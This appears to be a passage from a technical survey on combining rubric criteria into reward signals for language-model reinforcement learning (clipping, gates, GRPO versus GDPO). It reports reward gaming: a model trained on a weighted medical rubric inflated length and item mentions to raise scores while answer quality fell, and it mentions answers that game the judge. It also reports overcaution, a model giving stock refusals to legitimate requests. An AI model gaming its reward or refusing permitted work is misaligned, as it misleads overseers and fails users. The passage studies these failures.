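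Neither of these answers is a strict improvement on the other. When one answer does strictly improve on another, the first two parts add up to the total gain from the extra criteria it meets, divided by the number of criteria. This is positive whenever every gain is positive, so unequal gains alone can't reverse a strict Pareto improvement, though noise can.

Fan and colleagues tried to equalise the gains by using the correct labels to rescale each criterion. The reward then ranked 70.3% of answer groups entirely correctly, down from 75.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's noise. Turning the scores into yes-or-no verdicts instead gave only 31.4%, because it produced many ties.

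### Which combination rules keep strict improvements?

A weighted average with positive weights rises with every strict improvement in the verdicts. Many other rules used in training do not.

| Rule | Does every strict improvement raise the reward? | A gain the rule can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average with positive weights | Yes | None |
| Weighted sum with negative totals clipped to 0 | No | A rise from −0.40 to −0.12 |
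| Zero reward if an essential criterion fails | No | Any gain that leaves the essential criterion unmet |
| Minimum, or all-or-nothing | No | Meeting six of seven criteria instead of five |
| Groups that count only when complete | No | One more criterion in a group that stays incomplete |
| A single rating from 1 to 10 | Not with ten or more criteria that vary freely | At least one gain, since there are too few values |

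Clipping negative scores to 0 can give a better answer the same reward as a worse one. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a HealthBench rubric for a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding heavily. An early instruction to call for help earns 10 points, mentioning fluids earns 7 and giving the right dose of clotting factor earns 8. Failing to direct the user to emergency help loses 10. An answer that does nothing right scores −10/25 = −0.40 and one that only mentions fluids scores −3/25 = −0.12, but both are clipped to 0.

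Whether the two answers about the bleeding patient tie depends on when scores are clipped. The pseudocode that Ravichandran and colleagues give clips each answer's score, so the two answers tie. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows negative scores for single conversations, and *InclusionMed* (2026) clips only the final average for HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test. Under either of these methods, the two answers would keep different scores.

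Clipping can still be useful when scores are noisy. Fan and colleagues limit each criterion's score to a range estimated from the current group of answers, so that no extreme score dominates. This ignores gains outside the range, but it raised the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 77.2%. With a stronger judge on a separate set of test prompts, clipping did slightly worse than the raw scores, 81.0% against 81.6%.

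*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate that sets the reward to zero if an answer clearly fails an essential criterion. *CARE* (2026) does the same if an answer breaks a rule against gaming the judge. Both gates stop an answer from making up for a serious failure with many small successes, but they also give all failing answers the same reward.

A designer can give an essential criterion priority without creating ties by adding a bonus for passing it, as in the taxi example, where a child seat came before safety. If s is the weighted average, from 0 to 1, the reward can be (1 + s)/2 for an answer that passes and s/2 for one that fails. Every passing answer then ranks above every failing one, and the reward still rises with every strict improvement.

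For yes-or-no criteria, taking the minimum rewards only answers that meet every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this all-or-nothing reward with rewarding the fraction of criteria met when training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The model scored 51.4% on the paper's benchmark before training, 58.1% after all-or-nothing training and 53.6% after fractional training. The benchmark gives credit only for meeting every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. A half-and-half mixture of the two rewards is strictly monotone, but its result is unclear because the reported average is 55.7%, while its three category scores average 52.8%.

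Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. Ten values allow strict monotonicity on at most nine criteria that vary freely, and many of their rubrics are longer. Yet this reward gave the best overall results, ahead of the explicit weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

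Respecting every listed criterion doesn't protect the unlisted ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used).

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
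| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to write answers four times as long. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

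In tests on the untrained model's answers, naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its key recommendation and gaining a mention of one more item.

Adding clarity to the rubric would stop a longer, less clear answer from counting as a strict improvement, but the experiment shows that the rate at which the reward trades one criterion for another also matters. Scoring the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none.

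Ties also hinder training. When all the criteria formed a single group, about two thirds of the answer sets had the same reward for every answer. The model could learn nothing from those sets, and its coverage was lower than with several groups.

### Losing the order and losing the size of a difference

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that puts all answers in the right order can make learning very slow if its rewards hardly vary across the typical answers of the model being trained. For example, replacing a reward r with 0.5 + 0.01r preserves the order but shrinks the average policy-gradient signal a hundredfold.

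Averaging many criteria into one reward can reduce its variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows that the average of several groups' scores varies less than each group's score, if the groups have equal variances and aren't perfectly correlated. With five uncorrelated groups and equal weights, the variance of the average is a fifth of a single group's.

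Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, rescales the rewards. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

(its reward − the group's average reward)/the group's standard deviation.

This undoes the hundredfold shrinkage, but it also removes real differences in size. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, their totals are 0 and 1. If the second answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. The better answer still comes first, but its lead is the same whether it earns one reward or two.

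GDPO, their alternative, rescales each reward separately and then adds the results. The second case now gives −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then rescales the sums over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps them in a stable range without changing their order.

Both methods respect every strict improvement within a group if the total reward does. GDPO in effect sums the rewards after weighting each by 1 divided by its standard deviation in that group. Every reward that varies gets a positive weight, so a strict improvement always gets a higher advantage. However, the weighting changes how much each reward counts relative to the others. Among 16 answers, for example, GDPO gives a criterion that only one answer meets about twice the weight of a criterion that eight meet.

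Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the two cases, but the model trained that way never learned the format. On mathematics problems with a length limit, GDPO usually did better, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few tests.

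Giving rare successes extra weight can also magnify noise or minor goals. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four runs that rescaled each reward separately. None beat a single reward that put correctness first, but one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these runs are weak evidence against the method.

Changing the weights often had little effect in the mathematics experiments. Halving the weight on keeping answers short barely changed how many exceeded the length limit, because brevity is much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. However, this reward does not increase when a wrong answer becomes shorter, even though that is a strict improvement.

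### One score or several?

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with two heads on the same hidden state. One head learns an overall score from preferences, and the other rates several attributes. Using the overall score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute ratings.

The attribute ratings still helped during training, because they shaped the hidden state that both heads share. When Zhang and colleagues trained two separate models and combined their scores, the weaker attribute model made the result worse. In a test that picked the best of up to 405 answers, the combination did worse than an ordinary single-score model.

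Training on rubrics gives similar results. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores individual steps of a solution separately from the final answer. Merging all the scores into one scalar gave an average accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 72.5% when they stayed separate. In the *RAR^2* experiments, training on one class of criteria at a time beat the plain weighted sum by about 0.7 points on average, but a weighted sum without the unreliable criteria beat it by more than 2 points.

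*Pragma-VL* (2026) found a large difference in the other direction when training a model that handles images and text to be both safe and helpful. With a single-head reward model, the trained model gave stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike, and its scores fell far below their starting point. With a reward model that had parallel heads for the different goals, the trained model improved. GRPO gives each answer a single advantage in both cases, so the failure shows that the single-head model had learned a poor reward, not that one number couldn't express a good one.
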